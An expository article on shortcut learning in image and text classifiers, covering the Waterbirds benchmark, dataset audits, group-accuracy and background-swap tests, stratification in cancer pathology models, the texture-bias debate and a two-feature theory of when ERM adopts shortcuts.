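# Shortcut learning: why models trained only to fit their labels fail when the data change, and what extra information prevents it

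## What shortcut learning is and how labels leave the rule open

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model gets its training answers right by relying on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. The problem arises in supervised classification, where a model learns to assign labels from examples that people have labelled. It causes errors when the cue and the right answer no longer occur together in the data the model is used on. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in pasture may learn to respond to the grass, and then miss a cow on a beach.

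A common test case is an image set called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, and "landbird" for every other species. The researchers put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land in the training images, but split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test images. The table also covers a harsher variant, Waterbirds-100%, whose training images show every waterbird on water and every landbird on land.

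| Bird and background | Training images | Training images, 100% variant | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,694 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,101 | 642 |

Sagawa and colleagues give the training total, 4,795, and the smallest count, 56. *ExMap* (2024) and *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) both list all four training counts. The two papers give the same counts, which add up to 4,795.

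Suppose a rule ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" if it shows water and "landbird" otherwise. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images right, or 95.0%, but gets all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land wrong. On the test images it scores 50%, no better than random guessing.

### The working vocabulary

Most classifiers learn by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the labelled training examples and pursuing no other objective:

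$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of examples and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. The loss $\ell$ grows as the model's output gets further from the label. The formula has no term for birds or for backgrounds. It weights every image equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land together have 1.2% of the total weight.

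A core feature is the property of the input that defines the intended label, here the bird. A shortcut feature, which many papers call a spurious feature, is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere, here the background. A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on helping rare groups that nobody has annotated, follows the usual convention of calling landbirds on land and waterbirds on water the majority groups and the other two the minority groups. A group label is an annotation that identifies an example's group.

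Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any one group. The background-only rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0% on both the training and test images, even though its average accuracy in training is 95.0%.

An environment is a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital. The

 strength of the correlation between the shortcut and the label differs between environments. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) includes an example with two training environments of bird photographs, in which the label and background correlate to different degrees. An environment usually contains several groups. Someone can record an image's environment knowing only where the image came from, even if they haven't noticed the background.

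Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is used on. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) identifies two such differences in Waterbirds, a change in the background's association with the label and a change in the proportions of the two kinds of bird. The first accounts for nearly all of the shift that matters here. According to the counts in the table, the share of waterbirds that appear on water drops from 95% in the training images to 50% in the test images, while the share of images that show waterbirds only drops from 23.2% to 22.2%.

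### What the labels can decide

Supervision is biased when core and shortcut features usually agree in the training data but disagree in a few examples, such as 240 images in the ordinary Waterbirds set. It is incomplete when they never disagree in the training data, as in Waterbirds-100%, so the labels fit either rule. These are working definitions, and the terms are not settled. Liu and colleagues, for instance, describe the incomplete case as one in which some groups in the test data are absent from training.

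In the incomplete case the labels cannot settle the matter, and the proof takes two lines. Let $b$ be the rule that reads the bird and $s$ the rule that reads the background. For every training example,

$$b(x_i) = s(x_i) = y_i, \quad\text{so}\quad \ell(b(x_i),y_i) = \ell(s(x_i),y_i).$$

The two rules have the same loss on each image, so they also have the same average loss, the same weighted average under any weights, and the same maximum. Their losses would still be equal if we switched to another loss function that takes only the outputs and the labels, or added a million more images of the same kind.

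Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about the 100% variant, where waterbirds are coded 0 and landbirds 1. They imagine that the task was instead to classify backgrounds, with water coded 0 and land coded 1. Every label would stay the same, but the background would now be the core feature and the bird the distraction. The right rule therefore depends on what someone wanted the model to learn, which the label file doesn't record.

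Training still produces some model, so something other than the labels determines which rule it learns. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images, based on the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would use shape, but the network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear in any corner. The network was fully connected, meaning that each unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.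 The designer's choice of architecture would therefore have changed the rule learned from the same images and labels.

With biased supervision, the training labels do contain evidence against the shortcut. A rule that recognises every bird makes no errors on the 4,795 training images, while the background-only rule makes 240, an error rate of 5.0%. If each group counts equally, the background-only rule's error rate rises to 50%. Methods that raise worst-group accuracy by rebalancing the groups work by giving this evidence more weight.

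ERM could distinguish the two rules, but it may not learn the better one. A large network can also bring the training loss close to zero by using the background to classify most images and memorising the exceptions. The results Sagawa and colleagues report for ordinary ERM on Waterbirds are consistent with this. The network reached 100% training accuracy on every group but 60.0% test accuracy on the worst group, so it fitted the rare training images without learning enough about birds to classify new images of the same kind reliably.

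Liu and colleagues ran ERM on both versions of the data, which gives a rough measure of how much the 240 disagreeing images help. Worst-group accuracy was 64.9% on the 95% version and 46.4% on the 100% version. When they trained and tested models on the bird alone, with the background removed, the figures were 85.6% and 83.0%. Switching to the 100% version therefore lowered accuracy by 18.5 points with the background visible, but by only 2.6 points with it removed. A network can learn about birds almost as well from the 100% version, but that version has no images in which the background predicts the wrong label.

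Neither ERM result matches what a model would score by using only the bird or only the background. A model that used only the background would have scored 0% on its worst group, so even the networks trained on the 100% version had learned something about the birds. Their scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points against 1.5. More variation would be expected if the data leave the choice of rule open, but the spread alone is weak evidence.

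The line between the two situations is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. If annotators mislabelled 1% of a set this size, about 48 labels would be wrong, nearly as many as there are waterbirds on land. A few examples that disagree with the shortcut might therefore be the evidence that rules it out or just labelling mistakes, and the training loss is computed the same way for both.

### Names for the same problem

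The term "shortcut learning" comes from a 2020 article by Geirhos and colleagues. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. They argued that many failures researchers had been studying separately, under headings such as "dataset bias" and "covariate shift", were symptoms of one problem. They also found it in animals. In one maze experiment, rats used the smell of the paint to tell apart colours that their eyes should barely have been able to distinguish.

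People still use the older names, often interchangeably. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), proposes a more precise usage. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, where a feature irrelevant to the intended task correlates with the label. A shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A dataset can therefore contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses.

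The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds spend more time on water in the wild, while a photographer's signature might appear only on the waterbird pictures because of how the pictures were collected. More careful sampling can remove the signature's correlation with the label, but even a perfectly representative sample of wild birds would show most waterbirds on water. The survey's definition of a spurious correlation doesn't depend on the correlation's strength, and it explicitly includes perfect correlations, which are the incomplete case.

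"Clever Hans" was a horse that appeared to understand human language but was in fact responding to the questioner's facial expressions. When the term is applied to a model, it means that the model relies on a shortcut. The term "confounder" is more confusing. In causal inference, it means a common cause that makes two things correlate, but many machine-learning papers use it for the shortcut feature itself, which in this example would be the background. In the survey's causal account, the confounder is the bird, because its characteristics determine both where it lives and which label it gets. The survey recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning.

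### Why an ordinary test set does not reveal it

The standard way to test a classifier is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. This catches overfitting, where a model has learned peculiarities of individual training images that do not recur in new ones. It does not catch a shortcut such as relying on the background, because a random split gives the held-out images the same link between background and label as the training images. In Geirhos and colleagues' scheme, a shortcut differs from an overfitted rule in that it passes the held-out test and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set.

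In Waterbirds, the minority groups make up 5% of the training distribution, so a model could get every one of their images wrong and still score 95% on a random held-out sample. Sagawa and colleagues weighted their average test accuracy by the group proportions of the training set, so it estimates accuracy on such a sample. Ordinary ERM averaged 97.3% by this measure but scored 60.0% on the worst group.

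Waterbirds is artificial, but the same gap appeared in two datasets whose correlations nobody had added on purpose. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. In MultiNLI, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" and "nothing" tend to accompany contradiction. Average accuracy was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

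Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could combine that with how common pneumonia was there. Held-out scans from the original hospitals have the same tokens and disease rates, so a model that relies on the tokens could score as well on them as one that relies on the appearance of the lungs. The difference between the two models would show up only on scans from a new hospital.

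Computing worst-group accuracy on the held-out data would help, but it requires group labels, so someone must already suspect the shortcut. It also requires enough images from each group. Sagawa and colleagues could balance their validation and test sets because they made the images themselves, and they caution that a typical project would have a validation set as skewed as its training data. A random sample of 1,000 images from the Waterbirds training distribution would contain about 12 waterbirds on land, so a single image would change that group's accuracy by about eight percentage points. Under incomplete supervision, the sample would contain no images from that group, and drawing more from the same source would not add any.

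## Finding shortcuts in a dataset and in a trained model

Researchers can start looking for shortcuts before they train a model. Most datasets include more about each example than its label, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph. If one of these attributes predicts the label, and a network can infer the attribute from the input, the network could use it as a shortcut. Tests on the trained model can then show whether it relies on the attribute.

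### Auditing the data

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure for this first step, called G-AUDIT. It scores each recorded attribute on utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute is risky only if it scores high on both. The name of a hospital might predict a disease well, but a model that sees only scans cannot use it unless the scans contain some trace of the hospital.

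The utility score is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain the label is before the attribute is known. $H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the Waterbirds training images, the label has an entropy of 0.78 bits, and knowing the background reduces this by 69%, to 0.24 bits. In the test images, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, knowing the background does not reduce the entropy. The calculation needs only the labels and the attributes. Drenkow and colleagues also correct it for chance, because an attribute with many categories can seem to predict the label a little even when the two are unrelated.

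Measuring detectability does require training. The researchers divide the data into several parts, train a network on all but one to predict the attribute from the input, and use it to predict the attribute in the remaining part. They repeat this for each part, so that every example gets a prediction. The score is the mutual information between the true and predicted attributes.

However, a network might guess the attribute by recognising the label. If a disease changes how a scan looks, and one hospital treats most of the patients who have it, a network could infer the hospital from the disease alone. Drenkow and colleagues prevent this by training a separate predictor for each value of the label. They skip this step when the inputs influence the label, as when a patient's condition affects whether the patient dies. In that case, holding the label constant would create a false correlation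 between its causes. For example, among patients who died, those without trauma wounds are more likely to have had a disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated among all patients.

The researchers then rank the attributes, and someone who knows the subject has to judge the ones that score high on both measures, because a core feature would also score high on both. If the Waterbirds files had a column for species, it would have a higher utility than the background, and you couldn't tell from the scores that species was the legitimate feature.

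Drenkow and colleagues applied the procedure to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, with the diagnoses reduced to malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

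Year, height and width have nothing to do with the lesion, but they can indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network could not read off the original height. It recovered the height anyway, presumably from other traces that the camera or the resizing left. Age predicted malignancy almost as well as these attributes did, but the network could barely detect it. Skin colour was easier to detect but did not predict malignancy, so a model would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut here. The model could still be less accurate on some skin colours for other reasons, such as having seen too few examples.

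A utility of 0.05 looks negligible next to the background's score in Waterbirds, but Drenkow and colleagues caution against comparing scores between datasets. To show how much a shortcut with such a score could harm a model's performance, they insert an artificial marker, such as a watermark in a fixed position, that at first matches the label on every image. They then flip the marker on a random share of the images, always fewer than half, which lowers its utility but leaves it perfectly detectable. They train a model at each level of utility and test it twice, first on images with the same link between marker and label, then on images where the marker always contradicts the label.

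The loss in performance is the difference in AUC between those two tests. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. At the utility levels of year, height and width, the AUC fell by about 0.2. The researchers treat this as an approximate upper bound, because a real attribute is harder to detect than the marker and its correlation with the label will rarely reverse completely.

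There is some evidence that the scores pick out attributes that matter to trained models. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, reports that the method reliably identified nearly imperceptible artifacts in a test that used hundreds of trained models. Drenkow and colleagues also audited 34,386 intensive-care records and trained a network to predict death from them. They then froze the network, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict each attribute. The more detectable an attribute was, the better the new layer usually predicted it, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.92 depending on the model used to measure detectability. This shows that the network's internal features contain information about the attributes, but not that its predictions depend on them.

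Attributes also overlap, so a low score for one attribute does not show that a model will perform equally well across the groups it defines. In a dataset of 5,201 passages from medical records, used to identify stigmatising language about patients, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of the three tasks. But the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore perform differently by race and sex without detecting either directly.

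G-AUDIT's main limitation is that it can only score attributes that someone recorded. It flagged image height and width, which every image file records. If doctors had drawn pen marks around the lesions that worried them, the audit could not have scored the marks unless a column noted them. Excluding incomplete records can also hide a shortcut. The researchers left out skin images with any missing attribute value, but in the intensive-care data, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as the absence of a temperature reading. Doctors may order fewer tests for patients who seem well, so a missing value can help predict the outcome.

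### Comparing accuracy across groups

The most direct way to test a trained model for shortcuts is to compare its accuracy across groups that share a label. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water is more informative than comparing either group with landbirds, since a model may do worse on all waterbirds because they make up only 23% of the training images.

The precision of the comparison depends on the smallest group. For a group of $n$ images and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error is

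$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model's true accuracy on a group is 60%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 1.9 points for the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set, but 14 points for a group of only 12. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately kept both the training and validation data small and strongly biased. They found that having so few minority images made choosing between models unreliable.

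A clear gap shows that the model fails on a group but not why. In CelebA, blond men may tend to have shorter hair than blond women, so low accuracy on blond men could come from the model using either sex or hair length. Grouping the images by hair length as well would help separate the two explanations, but it would split an already small group into even smaller ones.

### Testing at new sites

Someone who has no particular shortcut in mind can still test the model on data from another place. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) did this with pictures from twenty camera traps, automatic cameras that biologists leave outdoors to monitor animals. A camera trap stays in one spot, so its pictures share a background, and some species visit that spot more often than others. A model can therefore use the background as a clue to the animal. The researchers trained models on pictures from a few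 locations and tested them on pictures from other locations. Accuracy was poor at the new locations, and it dropped more for classification than for detection, which only requires finding the animal in the picture.

That difference could mean that the classifiers had learned which species go with which scene, or that species are harder to tell apart under unfamiliar lighting. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

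Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute the sometimes catastrophic drops in accuracy in a new region both to new backgrounds and to species absent from the training data. A model would fail to name those species even if it ignored the background. *WildIng* (2026), for example, studies geographical shift using the same twenty-camera dataset, from the southwestern United States, which has 16 classes, and another from African savanna, which has 46. Testing only on species that both regions share would remove this source of error but leave much of the data unused.

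An automatic detector cropped the African images in *WildIng* around single animals, which suggests another check. If a classifier given only such crops still fails at a new location, the scenery outside the crop cannot be the reason, but light, camera quality or the background left inside the crop could be.

In medicine, the equivalent test uses scans from another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, including 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They trained networks for a simulated pneumonia screening task on X-rays from several selections of these hospitals, then tested them on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. Geirhos and colleagues took their example of a network that identified the hospital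 system and did badly at new hospitals from this study.

Researchers can compare a model's accuracy on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data with its accuracy at other hospitals. A drop shows that something the model relied on has changed, but it doesn't identify the cause, because hospitals differ in their machines, their patients and how they record diagnoses. To attribute the drop to the model recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from, researchers need further evidence, such as a test of whether a network can tell the hospitals apart. Good accuracy at a new hospital is also limited evidence that the model doesn't use a shortcut, because that hospital may mark its X-rays with the same tokens and have similar disease rates.

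### Swapping the background

A new site changes many things at once, whereas a background swap changes only one. The tester cuts the object out of each picture, pastes it onto different backgrounds and checks whether the model's answer changes. For birds $i = 1, \dots, n$ and a model $f$, the share of answers that change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\text{bird}_i,\text{water}) \neq f(\text{bird}_i,\text{land})\big].$$

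When each bird is shown on both land and water, the share of answers that change with the background is 100% for a rule that uses only the background and 0% for one that uses only the bird. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds test set in nearly this way, but put each bird on only one background, so researchers can use it only to compare group averages. That comparison can understate how much a model relies on the background. If moving 100 waterbirds from water to land changes 20 of a model's answers from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, its accuracy falls by only 5 points, although the background changed 35 answers.

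To find out what a trained model uses, the tester has to change the test images without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues retrained their networks when they removed the backgrounds, so their result shows how much a network can learn from the birds, not how much a network trained on the full pictures uses them.

Of the tests so far, a swap gives the strongest evidence that a particular feature causes a particular answer, but the tester has to suspect the feature and be able to edit it. Replacing a lake with a forest is fairly easy, while making an X-ray look as if it came from another hospital would mean changing every trace that the machine left. Pasting can also leave hard edges or mismatched lighting, which may change the model's answer. Pasting each bird onto another picture of the same kind of background helps check for this. If the answers change almost as often as they do when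 water replaces land, the editing is probably causing the changes.

### Holding a suspected shortcut constant

When testers cannot edit a suspected shortcut, they can instead examine only cases that share the same value of it, a method called stratification. Within one stratum, the shortcut cannot help the model tell cases apart.

In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues used this approach on models that predict a tumour's molecular features from microscope images of its tissue. Hospitals would like such models to replace or supplement slower and more expensive laboratory tests. The study covered more than 8,000 samples from patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, and compared several leading types of model.

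One of its examples is about mutations in BRAF, a gene involved in cancer. In colorectal tumours, these mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A model can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well by recognising MSI, without detecting any sign of the mutation itself.

Some made-up numbers show how the overall score can hide this. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 tumours have MSI and that 75 of these have a BRAF mutation, compared with 50 of the other 850. A model that detects only MSI would flag 75 of the 125 mutated tumours, or 60%, and 75 of the 875 others, or 8.6%. Its AUC is

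$$\frac{1 + 0.600 - 0.086}{2} = 0.76.$$

The model gives every tumour with MSI the same score, so its AUC among those tumours is 0.5. The same is true among the tumours without MSI. The model's apparent skill comes entirely from comparisons between tumours with MSI and tumours without it.

The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the real models' accuracy fell substantially within subgroups such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with MSI, although it stayed above chance as far as the published summaries indicate. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* reports that Dawood and colleagues also used permutation tests. A permutation test compares an observed relationship with those that appear after random shuffling, to judge whether chance could explain it. Confusing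 MSI with BRAF status matters to patients because the two indicate different treatments.

The researchers also compared the models with a simple baseline, the tumour's grade, which a pathologist assigns by judging how abnormal the tissue looks. On some prediction tasks, the models were just over 80% accurate, compared with around 75% for grade alone, so they added little to what a pathologist already knew. This does not prove that the models used grade, since two methods can reach similar scores with different information, but the drop within strata makes it more likely that they were using much of the same information.

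Like G-AUDIT and group accuracy, stratification works only if someone has recorded the shortcut. It can also discard genuine evidence. If a mutation changes the tissue in ways that raise its grade, comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the evidence of the mutation, and a fall in accuracy within grades would then overstate the model's dependence on a shortcut. This objection is weaker in the MSI example if the clinical purpose is to tell the two conditions apart, because a model that cannot do so within the MSI group does not serve that purpose. Dawood and colleagues conclude that current models are not suitable substitutes for molecular testing, but that doctors could use them cautiously to decide which patients to test first.

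### Clustering the model's explanations

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which can find shortcuts that nobody has recorded or suspected. SpRAy starts from attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a model's answer for one image. Looking through thousands of maps by hand would take too long, so SpRAy groups similar ones together.

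The first step is to compute a map for each image, often for all images of one class. The tester then adds up the values within the cells of a coarse grid, so that small shifts in position matter less, and measures how similar each pair of maps is. These similarities form a network $W$ in which strong links join similar maps. Spectral clustering, in its standard form, examines the matrix

$$L = D - W,$$

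where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each map's total link strength. If the network consists of $k$ separate pieces, exactly $k$ of the eigenvalues of $L$ are zero. If the pieces are nearly separate, $k$ eigenvalues are small and the next one is clearly larger, which suggests how many distinct strategies the model uses. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to larger datasets by using the eigenvectors to place every image on a two-dimensional plot, where a person can look for unusual clusters.

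Delzer and Bender recount the well-known case of a model that recognised horses from a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. The maps highlight the corner in tagged pictures and the animal in pictures where the model relies on the animal. A person who opens a few images from the cluster of corner maps can see the tag straight away, without having suspected copyright tags beforehand. The 2019 work also applied SpRAy to recordings of a network playing video games, including 941 moments from *Video Pinball*. The clusters of maps matched phases of play that the researchers had earlier identified by hand, and separated them more clearly than clusters of the game frames themselves did.

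A copyright tag is an easy shortcut to find because it is small and always in the same place. Attribution maps show which parts of an image a model used, but not which properties of those parts. If a model identified a bird by the colour cast of the photograph, the map might still highlight the bird and show no sign of a problem. A background that surrounds the object and varies from picture to picture is also harder to cluster than a corner tag.

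Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy as a source of group labels. On data with very few minority examples, they ran several shortcut-correction methods twice, once with the true group labels and once with labels derived from SpRAy's clusters. In their tests, SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the imbalance was severe, but they still consider it the only broadly suitable alternative to labelling the groups by hand. When supervision is incomplete, the model can use the same shortcut for every training image, so there may be only one cluster. A person could notice that its maps all highlight the background, but would have no other cluster to compare them with.

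### The dispute over texture bias

Even a controlled test can mislead researchers about which feature a model uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made cue-conflict images, such as one with the shape of an aeroplane and the texture of a clock, using neural style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. People mostly named the shape, while the networks mostly named the texture. Many researchers took this to mean that such networks are inherently biased towards texture.

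Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise several objections to the test. Style transfer copied the colours and local shapes of the "texture" object, such as parts of its outline, along with its texture. It also spread the texture over the whole picture, while the shape appeared only once, which gave the networks more evidence for the texture. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes of the objects, which may have prompted them to attend to shape.

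Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 everyday categories and measured how much accuracy fell. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its category from a written list. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and four of the networks kept.

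| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

With basic training, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, lost far more accuracy when the researchers disrupted local shape than when they reduced texture. With a modern training recipe, the same network kept more than twice as large a share of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, so the weakness does not come from the convolutional design alone.

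The edits were not equally strong, so the comparison between texture and shape is less secure than it looks in the table. Burgert and colleagues measured the edits at nearly the same settings and found that the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Accuracy might have fallen further if they had removed more texture. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, which the researchers acknowledge could themselves affect a model. The comparison between people and networks avoids the problem of unequal edits because both saw the same edited images, and it still shows that networks with basic training depend much more on local shape than people do.

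The results differ partly because the tests use different definitions of texture. If the cue-conflict images carried local shape along with the texture, a network that relied on local shape would have chosen the "texture" answer. But the results would differ even if the cues were perfectly separated, because the cue-conflict test measures which cue a model follows when cues conflict, while the other test measures whether the model can do without a cue.

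A simple model shows the difference. Let $s$ and $t$ be the evidence from shape and texture, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model's answer be the sign of

$$a s + b t, \qquad b > a > 0.$$

In ordinary pictures, $s$ and $t$ agree and the model is always right. In a cue-conflict image they disagree, and the model always follows the texture because $b$ is larger. If a tester removes the texture by setting $t = 0$, the score becomes $as$, which still has the right sign, so accuracy does not fall. The same model would therefore show a complete preference for texture in the cue-conflict test and no reliance on it in the suppression test.

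The right test for a shortcut therefore depends on how the data will change in use. Suppressing a cue imitates a setting where the cue disappears, while making it conflict with another cue imitates a setting where it points to the wrong label. Suppose $s$ is the bird and $t$ is the background. This model would classify every bird correctly if a tester replaced all the backgrounds with plain grey, but it would still misclassify every waterbird shown against a land background.

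## Predicting the outcome when the shortcut lowers the training loss

A classifier that adds up evidence from two features, such as a bird and its background, learns how much weight to give each during training. We can sometimes predict which feature will get the larger weight. The simplest case is when the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. ERM then adopts the shortcut because that gives the lowest training loss, so the optimisation has worked correctly.

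A core feature can easily fail to determine the label. A scan may not show enough of a disease to settle the diagnosis, or annotators may make mistakes. Waterbirds is not an example, because the bird determines the label on every image, while the background matches it on only 95% of them.

### A threshold for two features

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, solves this case exactly for a classifier with only two inputs. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The core feature $Z$ and the shortcut $S$ also take the values $+1$ and $-1$, and they match the label with probabilities

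$$P(Z=Y)=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}, \qquad P(S=Y)=\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

The core feature's correlation with the label, $\gamma$, is the same in every environment, while the shortcut's correlation, $\rho$, varies. A correlation of 1 means that the feature always matches the label, 0 that it matches half the time, and $-1$ that it never matches. If the training data come from several environments, the values of $\rho$ affect the result only through their weighted average, $\rho_{\text{train}}$.

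A rule that follows the core feature has a training error of $(1-\gamma)/2$, and a rule that follows the shortcut has an error of $(1-\rho_{\text{train}})/2$. The shortcut rule therefore has the lower training error exactly when

$$\rho_{\text{train}} > \gamma.$$

Combining the two features cannot beat the better one. When they agree, the best guess is their shared answer, and when they disagree, the classifier has to side with one of them. Li assumes that the two features make their errors independently, so the share of examples where only the shortcut is right exceeds the share where only the core feature is right by

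$$\frac{(1-\gamma)(1+\rho_{\text{train}})}{4}-\frac{(1+\gamma)(1-\rho_{\text{train}})}{4}=\frac{\rho_{\text{train}}-\gamma}{2}.$$

Above the threshold, every time the classifier sides with the core feature, it raises its expected training error.

Training usually minimises a smooth loss instead of counting errors, so Li proves the same result for logistic regression. The classifier's score is $w_Z Z + w_S S$, and its answer is the sign of the score. The loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, the score multiplied by the true label. Li adds a ridge penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_Z^2+w_S^2)$, which discourages large weights. If $L$ is the average loss before the penalty, then swapping the two weights changes it by a simple amount:

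$$L(w_Z,w_S)-L(w_S,w_Z)=\frac{\rho_{\text{train}}-\gamma}{2}\,(w_Z-w_S).$$

Suppose $\rho_{\text{train}}$ exceeds $\gamma$ and the core feature has the larger weight. The right-hand side is then positive, so swapping the weights lowers the loss without changing the penalty. The best weights must therefore favour the shortcut. Li also shows that the weights have a positive sum, so the classifier gives the shortcut's answer for all four combinations of inputs. This result holds for any penalty strength above zero.

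Whether the shortcut does any harm depends on the test data. The shortcut rule's test error minus the core rule's is

$$\frac{\gamma-\rho_{\text{test}}}{2},$$

so the classifier does worse than the core rule if $\rho_{\text{test}}$ is below $\gamma$. It does worse than random guessing only if $\rho_{\text{test}}$ is negative. In Li's simulations, $\gamma$ was 0.55 and $\rho_{\text{train}}$ was 0.80, which gives the core rule an error of 22.5% everywhere. The shortcut rule's error would be 15% in a test environment where $\rho_{\text{test}}$ is 0.70, and 65% where it is $-0.30$. The same trained classifier would therefore beat the core rule in one place and do worse than guessing in the other.

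Li's other theorem covers a perfect core feature ($\gamma=1$) and a shortcut that usually, but not always, matches the label in training. Training still gives the shortcut some weight, because this raises the margin on the many examples where the features agree. But the best weights satisfy $0<w_S<w_Z$, so the core feature determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. The regularised classifier therefore makes no errors in any environment, even one where the shortcut always indicates the wrong label, although its scores are closer to zero when the features disagree.

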